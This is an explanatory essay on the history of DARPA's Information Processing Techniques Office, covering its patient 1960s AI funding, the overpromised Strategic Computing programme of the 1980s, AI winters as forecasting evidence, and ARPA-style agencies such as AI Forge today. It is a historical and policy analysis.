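# DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office as a model for government steering of AI research

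## What IPTO was and how its patient funding worked

On 20 May 2026 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, renamed its Information Innovation Office the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). The first IPTO opened in 1962 and paid for most of the early artificial intelligence research in the United States, along with much of the work behind interactive computing and the internet.

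In its announcement, DARPA (2026) said the name recalled the time when the agency began studying the core principles of computing and communication, a focus it wanted to sharpen again. In DARPA's *What's in a Name?* (2026), a podcast episode from the same day, the office's director, Patrick Lincoln, said he wanted to reconsider the foundations of AI. He listed three areas of work: AI itself, computer systems with security and privacy built in, and very large systems such as power grids or swarms of a million drones. The office would look for gaps in what AI can do, and Lincoln's deputy, J.F. Mergen, ruled out building new foundation models, the large general-purpose models that commercial laboratories train. Lincoln also hoped for algorithms that need far less hardware and power than today's.

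The officials were invoking IPTO's inventions and the funding method behind them. People who hold up IPTO as a model for government support of AI usually mean the funding method, and the renamed office has not gone back to it. The IPTO of the 1960s mostly went to people it already knew, whereas the renamed office invites proposals through standing public calls. In DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices*, a spokesperson promised a refined version of the call within weeks.

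### A careful military case

The agency was founded in 1958 and was called ARPA until 1972, when Congress added "Defense" to the name. Its computing office grew out of concern about command and control, the systems through which commanders gather information and direct forces. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) recounts that the Kennedy administration wanted better systems and that the Pentagon gave ARPA the job in June 1961. A study for ARPA that November treated an automated command system as the ultimate goal. The study also warned that people commonly overrated what computers could do at the time, and it recommended basic research on perception, problem solving, learning and decision making, which created an opportunity for AI.

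ARPA hired J. C. R. Licklider to run the office. He was an experimental psychologist who had worked on air defence at MIT and then learned digital computing at a consulting firm, Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). He was most interested in people and computers thinking together, and he expected machines that could think alone to take a long time. In 1958 he told the Air Force it would be 10 to 20 years before machines could do much military problem solving by themselves, and in 1960 he said it might take 500.

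Licklider's argument for funding AI was accordingly modest. He wrote in 1964 that AI researchers were working on problems that happened to be basic to command and control, and that their tools might turn out to be useful there. Kita finds that he carefully avoided promising an early application. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, puts his position more strongly, saying that he saw AI as central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to advanced command systems. Kita's long quotations from Licklider fit the weaker version better. Licklider, at least, did not justify funding AI with the kind of promise that later caused trouble for Strategic Computing, DARPA's big machine intelligence programme of the 1980s.

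### How the money moved

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the funding method most fully. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before it was finished, so Roland and Shiman had unusual access and little reason to flatter the agency.

IPTO's directors usually recruited staff by inviting colleagues from the field rather than running open searches. These recruits served for a few years and usually went back to research. The programme managers, who designed research programmes and chose whom to fund, therefore already had a view of which researchers were good. A manager talked to a researcher he knew, and they agreed in broad terms what the money would be for. Often no outside panel compared the idea with competing proposals. ARPA's director had to approve it, but a decision could come within weeks, sometimes days, while other agencies took months or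 years. Private firms and other Pentagon offices handled the contracts, so IPTO needed only a director, a few programme managers, an administrator and one or two secretaries.

After that the office largely left its favoured researchers alone. At least three university centres had generous contracts of three years at a time. Allen Newell, who led AI research at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that the agency's staff "didn't have any control over the money they'd given us". His group had described its plans to them only "in sort of general terms".

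IPTO also funded only a small group of institutions, starting with MIT and Carnegie Tech (Carnegie Mellon from 1967). Stanford became the third centre after John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, moved there in 1963, and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation, followed in 1966. The National Research Council describes a two-tier system, with these four at the top and nine universities below them, including Illinois, Texas and Columbia. Project MAC at MIT, which worked mainly on time-sharing (letting many people use one computer at once), had $2.3 million a year. About a third of that, a little under $800,000, went to AI, with few specific objectives.

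IPTO set few objectives, but Licklider still gave its research a direction. He wanted a network of "thinking centers", large shared computers that would combine a library with a partner for thought. Of the first nine organisations that IPTO funded in 1963, eight did work related to time-sharing. Four of the nine had money for AI, and according to Kita all four were also working on time-sharing. When Douglas Engelbart at SRI proposed building an interactive workstation around a local computer, which did not fit Licklider's plan, Licklider had him connect a display to a time-shared machine in Santa Monica instead. Engelbart remembered the first year as very unproductive.

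So Newell had freedom partly because his plans already suited the director. Knowing the director personally also helped. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), Licklider said he had taken on McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, the leading AI researcher at MIT, as consultants at BBN before he had any government money to give them.

### What the money bought

DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office*, a short official history, credits the office with fundamental advances in time-sharing, computer graphics, networking, microprocessor design, parallel processing and AI. The office's most famous project was ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. ARPANET's first four nodes went live in 1969, and by 1971 it connected fifteen ARPA sites.

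ARPANET is an awkward example of this method because IPTO chose the contractor through competition. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the project, advertised for bids, and BBN won the contract against other bidders. Roberts had personally encouraged BBN to bid, so some of the office's older informal practice remained. IPTO was evidently willing to use competition when it knew what it wanted built, and it kept the open-ended grants for work that nobody could specify in advance.

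In AI, the main product was trained researchers. Enrolment grew quickly at each of the centres, and their graduates took the subject to other universities and to companies. To build a community, Licklider urged the researchers he funded to visit one another. In an interview that appears in Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, he described how "we would get our gang together" at computer society meetings and talk late into the night. The National Research Council concludes that the agency's long and generous support created a scientific discipline.

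The first ideas in AI came before IPTO. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, and the Air Force paid for most of the early programs that Newell wrote with Herbert Simon. IPTO funded AI on a larger scale when others were losing interest. IBM had been an early backer, but around 1960 an internal report there strongly opposed broad support for AI.

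In those years, nobody built the automated command system that had justified the office, or a machine with general intelligence. AI took longer to produce returns than IPTO's other main investments, time-sharing, graphics and networking. Much of the commercial return came decades later, inside larger software products where few users would have recognised it as AI. The National Research Council calls the returns on the public investment "clearly enormous", but acknowledges that the benefits are hard to measure. Its account, which rests largely on published histories and interviews with leaders of AI research centres, is good evidence that IPTO's money built a field, but not a reliable guide to the return per dollar.

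### Patience and scrutiny

IPTO funded groups patiently, supporting them for years without asking for an early payoff. It also gave out money with very little independent review. Admirers of the office tend to conflate these two practices, but Project MAC is a good reason to consider them separately.

Licklider worked on the Project MAC proposal with Robert Fano, a former colleague at MIT. He then apparently reviewed it alone, without outside advice, and sent it to ARPA's director for approval. He left for IBM in 1964, directed Project MAC from 1967 to 1970, and returned in 1974 to run IPTO, which was still funding MIT. Ivan Sutherland, his successor at IPTO, made a similar move. He built up a graphics centre at the University of Utah, later joined it, and started a company there with colleagues.

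This looks bad by later standards. Roland and Shiman note the dangers that a few institutions set the agenda for everyone and that people with other ideas struggle to be heard. But they found few complaints and no significant charges of favouritism. The directors could have become much richer by other means, and even researchers outside the circle mostly accepted that the results were worth the money.

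That is decent evidence about the men involved but weaker evidence for the method, because a researcher whose idea was never funded would have left few traces for a historian to find. IPTO's managers said they dropped failing projects ruthlessly, but they are the only witnesses. The alternatives may have been poor in a very young field, since many of the people competent to review a proposal would have been asking for money themselves, though this excuse weakens as a field grows. An agency can also let outsiders choose whom to fund and still leave the recipients alone for years.

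### How the patience narrowed

The change began inside the office when Roberts became director in 1969 and set up a formal AI programme with subprogrammes and its own budget line. Someone now had to defend the programme each year to the Pentagon and Congress. Funding for the main university centres hardly fell, but demands for interim reports and tangible results rose.

Congress pushed in the same direction with the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield. Accounts disagree about its date and content, but the text is clear on both. The amendment, Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, became law on 19 November 1969 and barred the Pentagon from using funds under the act for any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". This test of relevance applied to research of every kind, although Roland and Shiman describe it as a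 ban on basic research.

The strict test was also short-lived. In *Public Law 91-441* (1970), the U.S. Congress required only a "potential relationship" to a military function and let the Secretary of Defense judge whether a project had one. It is hard to think of an IPTO project that would have failed this test. In the same act, Congress called for more government funding for basic science, with a larger share going through the National Science Foundation, the civilian agency for basic research.

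Yet the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to satisfy the first version. Roberts recalled more paperwork, more development work to balance the research, and submissions to Congress that emphasized AI's possible impact and played down the theory. Some of the shift was therefore in how the office described its work. The work itself changed more under George Heilmeier.

Heilmeier, an electrical engineer from the electronics company RCA, directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977. He put six questions to every proposal: what the limits of current practice were, what the state of the technology was, what was new in the idea, how success would be measured, what the milestones were, and how he would know that the researchers were making progress. These questions were reasonable and look almost routine today, but they shocked the AI centres. As he remembered it, a delegation told him that his job was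 to get money to good people without asking anything, and he thought they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon".

Heilmeier clashed with Licklider, who left in 1975. Basic research fell from about 60 percent of IPTO's spending at the start of the 1970s to 42 percent in the budget for fiscal year 1980, and the office's total budget stagnated under Heilmeier. He still supported AI, backing specialised computers for running AI programs and a simulated Navy command centre. Roland and Shiman think that he forced some useful reforms, but groups now had to say in advance what they would deliver.

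The speech understanding programme shows how much depends on the way a funder does this. Roberts started it in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a system that could understand any speaker using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, spoken by a limited number of people in a quiet room on a restricted subject. He committed $3 million a year for five years, nearly four times what Project MAC had spent annually on AI (not adjusted for inflation), and intended to continue the programme for another five.

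At the end of the programme, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it. Nobody could say for certain, because DARPA and the researchers had not fully agreed at the outset how to test the systems. Some of the agency's managers judged the programme a failure, and DARPA ended it without the second phase. Roland and Shiman write that it missed its benchmarks. Licklider maintained that it had met its main objectives but lacked a conspicuously good device to show for them. Because the test was in dispute, the historical record cannot settle who was right.

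The research continued after the programme ended. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, had developed a purely statistical approach during it that was very different from most AI work at the time. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and in 1997, 26 years after Roberts began the programme, the company released software that took dictation in continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. DARPA had returned to speech research in 1984 with stricter rules than those under which the Bakers' method began, including tests that managers and researchers agreed on beforehand. According to the National Research Council, annual evaluations on common tasks spread the best techniques quickly, though they may also have narrowed the range of approaches that researchers tried.

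IPTO became the Information Science and Technology Office in June 1986, during Strategic Computing. In 1991 DARPA divided the work between one office for computer systems and another for software and intelligent systems. DARPA later revived the IPTO name, then merged the office that used it into the Information Innovation Office in 2010. The 2026 renaming is therefore the name's second revival.

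## Boom, bust and overpromised military AI as evidence for forecasting

A common argument against forecasts of rapid AI progress is that AI has boomed and gone bust before, so it will again. In these busts, known as AI winters, funding for AI and belief in it fall sharply after unmet promises. Historians usually count two, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from the late 1980s into the early 1990s. DARPA was central to both, so the argument depends heavily on what happened at one agency.

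### The disputed winter of the 1970s

In the usual account, AI researchers promised too much in the 1960s and their sponsors lost patience. Herbert Simon, for example, predicted in 1960 that within 25 years machines would be technically able to do any human job in an organisation. American funding for machine translation largely ended after a critical official report in 1966. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a hostile review for Britain's Science Research Council, and British support declined. In the United States, the military relevance rules and Heilmeier's reforms constrained DARPA's AI work. Roland and Shiman call the late 1970s a winter, "or at least AI autumn".

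Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, rejects this account in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in *Communications of the ACM*. He looked for signs that the field had shrunk and found growth. SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Total ACM membership grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, when one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in print during the 1970s. Haigh doubts that Lighthill's review set off an international collapse, since the council had commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory in Edinburgh.

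Membership figures measure interest, though, which can grow while research funding shrinks. Haigh concedes that any slowdown at DARPA would have hurt most at the few elite laboratories it funded, and those laboratories did lose money under Heilmeier. DARPA's total funding, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 and was still below its 1970 level in 1979. People from the elite laboratories were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, and Haigh thinks this is why their few bad years came to be remembered as an AI winter across the whole field.

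This seems right, since a few laboratories struggled while the wider field nearly tripled its membership. One could reasonably count the episode as an AI winter or leave it out. Haigh does not doubt that there was a winter in the late 1980s, and agrees that funding and confidence in AI both declined then.

### Selling Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn agreed to become IPTO's director in 1979 on the condition that its budget grow, and by 1982 it had reached $82 million. He wanted much more. In October 1981, Japan had announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers. DARPA used the threat to win support in Washington, although American computing was ahead in nearly every respect. Kahn's proposal became Strategic Computing, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

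Kahn drew the programme as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would allow DARPA to build parallel computers, in which many processors work on parts of a problem at once. These computers would run AI software for vision, speech, language and reasoning, which would support military applications at the top. Kahn thought that if DARPA built up the lower layers, good applications would follow, though nobody could yet say exactly which. Roland and Shiman call this technology push.

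Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had run a NASA space centre. He preferred to choose a few machines for the military, set dates for them, and let the need for them pull the technology along. He also had to persuade Congress to fund the plan, and he thought he could not do that with Kahn's version. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly arrived from Xerox, rewrite the plan around applications.

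Kahn found the new version "inflammatory" but supplied the timetables Cooper wanted, on condition that nobody's name appeared on the document. He asked experts what their fields might achieve in five or ten years with enough money, and told them to be ambitious but realistic. Their conditional guesses became the programme's milestones. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, reports that observers at the time worried that success depended on "scheduled breakthroughs". One late invention low in the pyramid would delay everything above it.

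DARPA made this worse by starting the applications before the research they were meant to use. The contractor for the autonomous vehicle began work in August 1984. Some of the vision researchers who were supposed to supply it did not have contracts until a year later, and three did not sign until 1986.

### Three machines for three services

The Air Force was to get the Pilot's Associate, a set of five expert systems (programs that apply if-then rules drawn from human specialists) that would help a pilot plan missions, monitor the aircraft's condition and judge threats. According to a Good Science Project history of the applications, Lockheed demonstrated the system in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve and drew up a new mission plan, but took 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight. The engineers expected faster computers to close that gap. They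 had more trouble with tasks such as recognising certain manoeuvres and predicting where the aircraft would end up, and the project ended before it produced a system for real cockpits.

The Navy did better with its battle management programs. DARPA and the Navy set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, supplied it with the same data that headquarters received, and had experienced officers try out each version of the system. By 1987 the system could do some planning jobs in 90 minutes that had taken fifteen hours.

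DARPA intended the Autonomous Land Vehicle for the Army, which had not asked for it. The vehicle was supposed to drive itself 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, inspect a target and report back. Clinton Kelly, who managed the application, asked experienced vision researchers for reasonable milestones and then, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and he settled on milestones between theirs and his.

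Martin Marietta, the contractor, passed all four formal demonstrations. In May 1985 its vehicle followed a road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. In the summer of 1987 it crossed open country on a route it chose itself, avoiding gullies and bushes. By that November it could reach 20 kilometres an hour and steer around plastic rubbish bins.

Testing between the demonstrations went much worse. The vehicle behaved differently from day to day, depending on the light. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt tracked onto the road all caused errors, as did the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the surface. The engineers had hoped for one program that could follow any road, but one of their programs worked only on flat ground, another handled hills but not curves, and a third handled both but ran too slowly on the onboard computers.

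Martin Marietta always had another demonstration a few months away, so it used whatever would pass the next one. One subcontractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked on roads but could not be tested in a car park. The day after the successful run in November 1987, a review panel visited the site, and Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, complained that the company was "shopping" for existing techniques instead of using the new research. DARPA abandoned the milestones and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. A forecaster who judged the technology by its milestones would have thought it was on schedule.

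The programme as a whole ended quietly. Congress cut the Pentagon's research budget at the end of 1985, which cost DARPA $47.5 million, and further cuts followed. Managers drafted but never released a plan for a second phase, which moved "machine intelligence" from its own layer of the pyramid into "software". According to Salisbury, DARPA stopped mentioning Strategic Computing in annual reports and testimony to Congress after 1988. Funding continued under the old budget heading, increasingly for high-performance computing, and Congress did not ask for an accounting.

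### Thirty thousand rules

Expert systems are the clearest example of what went wrong, because DARPA set numerical targets for them and its reasoning was plausible. In 1983 existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 rules a second. DARPA promised cooperating systems with 30,000 rules running at 12,000 rules a second, fifteen times as many rules and at least 120 times the speed.

Faster computers could supply the speed, but people had to supply the rules, by questioning specialists and writing down how they made decisions. MYCIN, an expert system for medical diagnosis from the early 1970s, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, the effort needed for 30,000 rules is

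(30,000 ÷ 475) × 20 ≈ 1,260 person-years,

or 126 people working for all ten years of Strategic Computing on a single body of rules. No improvement in chips would have shortened the interviews.

This rough estimate may be too high. MYCIN was a research project, so some of its 20 person-years presumably went into working out the method. DARPA also knew that writing rules was slow, and it planned a "generic" expert system, a ready-made shell that would handle the reasoning, so that a programmer would only have to load the rules for a new subject. If the shell had made the work ten times faster, the total would have fallen to 126 person-years, which a well-funded project could have managed.

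However, the estimate assumes that the thousandth rule is no harder to add than the tenth. Rules can conflict with one another, and the number of pairs rises from about 113,000 with 475 rules to about 450 million with 30,000, roughly a 4,000-fold increase. Nobody would need to check every pair, but the difficulty of keeping the rules consistent grows much faster than the number of rules.

In 1984 DARPA hired two Californian start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build the generic shell, but neither succeeded. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, wrote in a 1987 encyclopedia article that the aim was now 10,000 rules or more. In his 1992 revision he predicted no speeds and wrote that the field had no theory of how to organise knowledge so that a rule-based system could grow and still behave intelligibly.

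Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, had already argued that expert systems relied on clever programming for narrow problems and had no general principle behind them. If he was right, a faster computer would have nothing to scale up. Machines eventually reached a trillion operations a second, a goal that one of the programme's managers had pursued for years, but they were of little use to expert systems.

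### Explanations for the failure, and some late returns

Salisbury's main concern is the money. She credits the programme with real progress in speech and language, but thinks its results were small relative to its cost and original goals, and that the Pentagon should stop overpromising on grand AI projects. Severo Ornstein and other computer scientists called the plan too optimistic in 1984, so her complaint does not depend on hindsight. It is harder to say whether the money was wasted, because that depends on what the by-products were worth, and Salisbury leaves out the one with the best-known dollar value.

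DART was a logistics planning program that American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report a claim that it was worth everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. *ARPA and SCI* (2018), a review of their book by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, cites a stronger claim. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, said that DART had repaid 30 years of the agency's AI investment within months. Neither work includes a calculation of the savings, and Reis was speaking about his own agency. Branwen also points out that the claim could equally show how inefficient military logistics had been. Reis's claim is decent evidence that the Pentagon found DART very useful, but the figure is too unreliable to use in a cost-benefit analysis.

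Parallel computing was a more solid success. Before the programme, it was unclear whether anyone could build, program and sell machines with thousands of processors. DARPA's contractors showed it was possible, although Thinking Machines, the best-known of them, later failed as a hardware maker. Speech recognition also reached its 1983 target of recognising continuous speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

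Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed "for want of connection". It produced useful components, but nobody joined them into the intelligent machines that DARPA had promised. Management was partly to blame, because three directors ran the computing office between 1983 and 1989, each with a different idea of how to combine the components.

Branwen thinks the managers hardly mattered, because the programme came too early. The work on expert systems supports this view, since the computers were ready but there was no generic expert system to connect to them. Roland and Shiman nearly agree, writing that the programme "went where the technology allowed it to go".

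The Army's vehicle is a more mixed case. DARPA also paid for NavLab, Carnegie Mellon's own test van, as a place to try riskier ideas. The researchers had no public demonstrations to prepare for and could drive the van slowly while they worked on accuracy. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student there, published a system that learned to steer from about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. It used a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to examples instead of following written rules. Strategic Computing's planners had discounted neural networks. In 1995 a later system, which combined this approach with older methods, drove 98 percent of the way from Washington to San Diego. Better management would probably have helped the Army's vehicle, but it is hard to see how the vehicle could have met its original targets.

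Branwen argues that in the 1980s computers were thousands of times too slow for neural networks, training datasets were thousands of times too small, and some details of the networks' design were wrong. These specifics make the argument more useful for forecasting than "the time was not ripe", which can explain almost any failure after the event. Modern neural networks keep improving as developers add data and computing power. Expert systems did not, so Branwen regards the two as different in kind.

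### What a forecaster can use

The record is a very weak base rate. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb for small samples, puts the chance that the next boom ends in a bust at (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where n is the number of past booms and s is the number that ended in busts. Two busts in two booms give 75 percent. If Haigh is right about the 1970s, there was only one bust, and the estimate drops to 50 percent. A single dispute among historians therefore changes the estimate by 25 points, and the rule also assumes that the next boom is like the previous ones.

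The money AI now makes does not protect it from a bust. Some AI systems were profitable in the 1980s too, and the commercial market for AI collapsed anyway. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, estimated that an expert system called XCON was saving it $40 million a year. A financial bust could happen again. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned about the risks of borrowing for AI (Reuters, November 2026, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

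But AI can keep progressing when funding falls. Speech recognition and self-driving research continued to advance through the AI winter of the late 1980s. This history gives some support to the view that investors will lose a lot of money on AI, but much less to the view that AI will stop improving.

The 1983 plan also shows why forecasters should separate measured trends from scheduled breakthroughs. Computers had been getting faster for decades, and DARPA's forecast that this would continue was broadly right. DARPA set a date for inventing a generic expert system too, but had no comparable trend to support it. Even a good trend can mislead if it measures the wrong thing, as rules per second did, because a system can apply its rules faster without containing any more knowledge.

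By this standard, forecasters in 2026 have better evidence, because researchers measure what the models can do. The evaluator METR (November 2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A forecaster can reasonably extend this performance trend for a while, at least for such tasks.

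The gap between the vehicle's demonstrations and its ordinary behaviour also has a modern counterpart. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions. Most of the mistakes were in visual perception. These models are far more capable than anything DARPA had in 1987, but a forecaster should still ask how often they are right every time.

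Finally, a forecast can have the wrong date or the wrong direction, and the two errors need different corrections. Forecasts for expert systems had the wrong direction, and another twenty years of faster computers would not have fixed those systems. Simon's 1960 forecast had the wrong date, as did later forecasts of a general-purpose reasoning machine by the early 1990s. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's article that month, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. One model produced them, mostly from a single prompt per problem, so the old failures are no longer good evidence that a general tool is impossible.

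Driverless cars also arrived later than predicted. Carnegie Mellon's work led to the DARPA Grand Challenge, a series of races for driverless vehicles in the 2000s, and Branwen doubts that Waymo, the robotaxi company, would exist without it. Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, they were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). That same month, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. A service on this scale came three decades after the drive to San Diego, and the cars still have trouble on unusual roads. Forecasters should expect similarly long delays where mistakes can kill people, and shorter ones for work such as mathematics, where a computer can check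 the answer.

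## Copying the model: ARPA-style agencies and public AI research today

Since 2002 the United States has created agencies modelled on DARPA for homeland security, intelligence, energy, health and infrastructure, and Britain and Germany have their own. DARPA and its British counterpart now run programmes that aim to make AI systems safer and more reliable.

The argument for using the model in this way has three premises: that IPTO's results came from its method, that other agencies can reproduce that method, and that industry neglects safety and reliability research, which leaves useful work for a public agency. Each premise is partly true, but the method governments copy today is quite different from the one IPTO used in the 1960s.

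### The model and where it fits

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) defines the ARPA model by what DARPA has in common with ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's version, which opened in 2009. Both are flexible organisations that answer to the top of their departments, have few layers of management, and can hire people outside the usual civil service rules, normally for three to five years. Their programme managers design their own programmes and choose projects by their own judgement. They also manage the projects actively, changing budgets and milestones during the work and sometimes cancelling projects.

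At ARPA-E, a manager can spend half of a three-year term designing a single programme. One programme, in 2010, paid for new ways to store electricity for the grid, but only if applicants could project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Outside experts score the proposals, but managers can disregard the scores. If ARPA-E had ranked proposals by score alone, it would have rejected about half of the projects it funded between 2009 and 2015. The agency could later drop projects that did badly, which made it safer to back ideas that divided the reviewers.

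Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model suits only some research. The agency needs a mission with measurable goals. The technology should be at an early stage, when few people have worked on it and it could still improve a great deal. There should also be some obstacle that keeps private companies from developing good ideas on their own. In energy, for example, a new technology needs a lot of capital and has to compete with established suppliers from the start.

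They suggest that the BRAIN Initiative, an American programme to understand the human brain, may not suit the ARPA model, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain. Research on AI interpretability, which tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people, could have the same problem. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do next, but an explanation could pass that test and still leave most of the model unexplained. An AI system's resistance to attack is easier to measure, because testers can count how many attacks succeed.

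### Two methods with one name

The IPTO of the 1960s does not fit this definition well. It was flexible and its managers chose projects at their own discretion, but they did little to actively manage the main AI centres. Programme managers did not usually set the direction either. Gilliam points out that the vision in early IPTO came mostly from its directors, and that programme managers often carried out someone else's idea (*A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, 2025).

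Azoulay and colleagues sort funders by who comes up with the ideas and who controls the work. Under the ARPA model, the funder does both. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, is at the opposite extreme. It picks good biomedical scientists and lets them choose their own research. IPTO treated Newell's group at Carnegie Mellon in much the same way. The success of the 1960s AI laboratories is therefore weak evidence for an agency with milestones and quarterly reviews, because they were funded by a different method.

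An earlier study by Azoulay and two other economists offers some evidence for the hands-off method. It found that the institute's scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants came with aims fixed in advance. Nobody has a comparison this good for IPTO, and medical research may be a poor guide to AI.

The evidence for the ARPA model is thin. Its reputation rests on the internet, GPS and other famous examples, which people chose because they succeeded. IPTO also launched Strategic Computing, which was well funded but never produced the machines it promised. A fair test would count every programme, but that is hard when a single success can justify many failures and may take decades to appear. In 2018 Azoulay and colleagues knew of only one line of quantitative work that used an ARPA agency's internal data. ARPA-E's awards lead to more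 patents than similar awards from the rest of the Department of Energy, and at least as many papers, but patents are a poor measure of the agency's progress towards its goal of transforming the energy industry.

IPTO began when computing was a new field with a handful of good research groups, and almost any funder with that much money and patience might have done well. Its method probably mattered, since IBM could have backed the same people but was losing interest. Still, the record does not show how much of IPTO's success came from its method and how much from entering the field early with ample money.

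### Too few agencies to learn from

Adam Russell had spent 11 years at ARPA-style agencies when the US health secretary put him in temporary charge of a new one, ARPA-H, in May 2022. He knew the job would be hard, but he wrote in Issues in Science and Technology (2023) that he had not appreciated "how little was actually known about what makes an ARPA tick".

He found plenty of advice, much of it contradictory. For instance, an ARPA should stay agile but build continuity, and it should drop many early ideas without dropping the good ones. Russell suggested treating the advice as predictions and testing them. Managers would estimate each programme's chance of success beforehand, and the agency would compare the estimates with the results. He said agencies avoid doing this because a record of failures gives their critics something to attack.

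Even an agency willing to experiment would wait a long time for an answer. Russell says the unofficial target is for 5 to 30 percent of programmes to succeed. Suppose one way of running an agency succeeds 10 percent of the time and another 20 percent, a huge improvement. Researchers would need about 200 programmes of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. ARPA-E has about 15 programme managers, who typically create one programme each in three years, so it would take about 80 years to create all 400. Azoulay and colleagues suggest smaller experiments, such as varying the length of projects or the frequency of reviews. These would be quicker, because an agency funds many more projects than programmes.

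It is also unclear which DARPA a new agency should copy. Gilliam notes that the agency has changed over time in how much oversight it faces, whether office directors or programme managers supply the vision, and how soon its research must be useful to the military. Stricter periods were not always worse. In the 2000s, DARPA often wanted one of the armed services to promise later funding before it would start a project, but it still made major advances in artificial arms that connect to the nervous system.

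The law now rules out some of what IPTO did. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 and related legislation required DARPA to open far more contracts to competition, publish a notice of any purchase above $10,000 and wait thirty days for bids. The rules also limited contact between officials and possible bidders, so a manager could no longer settle a project with a researcher over the telephone. Paul Losleben, a programme manager whom Gilliam quotes, had twice his former budget but felt he was accomplishing less. Ronald Ohlander, whose budget had grown from $14 million to $55 million, was less bothered. Their colleague Stephen Squires partly got around the rules with a loosely worded public call for ideas, which developed into DARPA's present "broad agency announcements".

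DARPA can still move quickly. DARPA (2024) reported that it had chosen 42 projects from 77 finalists at a two-day event on AI and biotechnology that December, using agreements it could award on the same day. Of the winners, 29 were new to the agency, and IPTO would probably have missed most of them because it relied on a closed circle of researchers. A new agency can therefore match IPTO's speed and be fairer to outsiders. It will have more trouble recreating the private conversations in which a manager and a researcher worked out a project together, and nobody knows how much of IPTO's success depended on those.

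### AI Forge and AICRAFT

The renamed IPTO runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025, recommended the programme. It covers interpretability, control (techniques for making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and robustness against deliberate attack. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight frontier-model companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that followed, sets 15 research challenges, and the organisers plan to revise it every six months.

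According to DARPA, nearly 130 universities responded to its request for information, which closed in June. GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website, describes the award process on its *About AI Forge* page. Each university can submit one five-page proposal per cycle. A Governing Council picks the finalists, hears their pitches and chooses the winners, and the non-profit Riverside Research negotiates the contracts. Projects last 12 months and end with a demonstration to the council. In late August 2026 the website listed no active projects, and in late October DARPA's programme page still listed no winners.

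The first cycle limited awards to $1.5 million per project, excluding computing costs. That is about a fifth of what IPTO spent each year on AI at Project MAC, one of its centres, which was about $8 million in 2026 prices.

AI Forge also gives its programme manager, Matthew Marge, less formal power than the ARPA model would. Azoulay and colleagues favour individual judgement partly because review panels tend to be biased against novel proposals. At AI Forge, companies and government agencies agreed on the problems, and a council picks the projects. Marge may have plenty of informal influence, but an unusual idea has to get past more people than it would at ARPA-E.

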